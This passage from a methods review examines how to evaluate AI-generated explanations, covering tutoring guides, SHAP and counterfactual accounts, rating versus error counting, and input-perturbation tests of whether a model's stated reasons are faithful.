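The two guides differed significantly only in caring, where the LLM's guide was ahead by 0.82 points. Since the overall score is the average of the two criteria, the difference in usefulness must have been about 0.2 points (p = 0.65). The LLM's guide tells tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies from that group opened with a phrase like "Great job" or "Good try". The guide may have taught novices to do what raises the score. Praise may help children to keep trying, but no pupils took part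 in the experiment, so it didn't measure whether they learned more.

The comparison with no guide may also overstate the guides' benefit, because the guided groups lost more of their least attentive readers. Cho and colleagues excluded people who couldn't recognize which steps were missing from their guide, a test that the group without a guide couldn't fail. They removed between 6 and 15 of the 100 participants in each guided group but only one in the unguided group.

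Readers' opinions of explanations can also match their measured understanding. Marusich and colleagues summarize a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues, in which people found LLM-written accounts of a model's prediction more convincing than the SHAP output or counterfactuals alone in about 90% of cases. When tested, readers of the accounts based on SHAP also tended to understand the model's reasoning much better, but their own decisions did not agree with the AI's any more often. More agreement would not be a success if the model were often wrong.

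### What a rating measures directly

Ratings measure an explanation's clarity directly if the raters resemble the people who will use it, because an explanation is clear if its readers find it easy to follow. Experts can also report whether an explanation fits what they know, such as whether a lender would normally see a borrower's debts as a reason to refuse a loan. These ratings are useful even if they haven't been confirmed on a task, because a loan officer who can't follow an explanation is unlikely to benefit from it.

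Ratings measure correctness less directly than counting errors against the source documents does. The experts and laypeople who compared templates with LLM explanations gave the templates quite different correctness scores, and the physicians' satisfaction was largely unrelated to whether the cited sources existed. Counting errors takes longer, but the result doesn't depend on how strict the raters are or how much they noticed.

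Testing whether an explanation is useful requires a task with a known right answer. For the mortgage system, loan officers could review a set of decisions that includes some bad ones, with and without the explanations. The researchers would count how many bad decisions the officers caught and how many good ones they wrongly overturned. An explanation that only made officers more trusting would lead them to overturn fewer good decisions but also catch fewer bad ones.

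Ratings cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful to how the system reached its answer, because a plausible reason looks the same whether or not the system used it. In *From XAI to Stories*, for example, some explanations came from LLMs that had received the forecast and its inputs but not how much each input had contributed. These explanations averaged 4.49 for accuracy and 4.38 for helpfulness, while those based on SHAP values averaged 4.53 and 4.30. "Accuracy" meant agreement with the information the LLM had received, so a high score did not show that the forecasting model had used the reasons given.

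Checking faithfulness means experimenting on the system. In the task about changing inputs, Lukassen and colleagues altered the three most influential inputs and ran the forecasting model again, which showed how those inputs affected the forecast. If a language model denies a mortgage and cites the applicant's low income as the reason, researchers could raise the income, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the model now approves the loan. A single application that is still denied would be weak evidence, since the applicant may have had other problems. But if the model still denied the loans after researchers raised the income in hundreds of applications where low income was the only reason given, its explanations would be unfaithful, however highly loan professionals had rated them.
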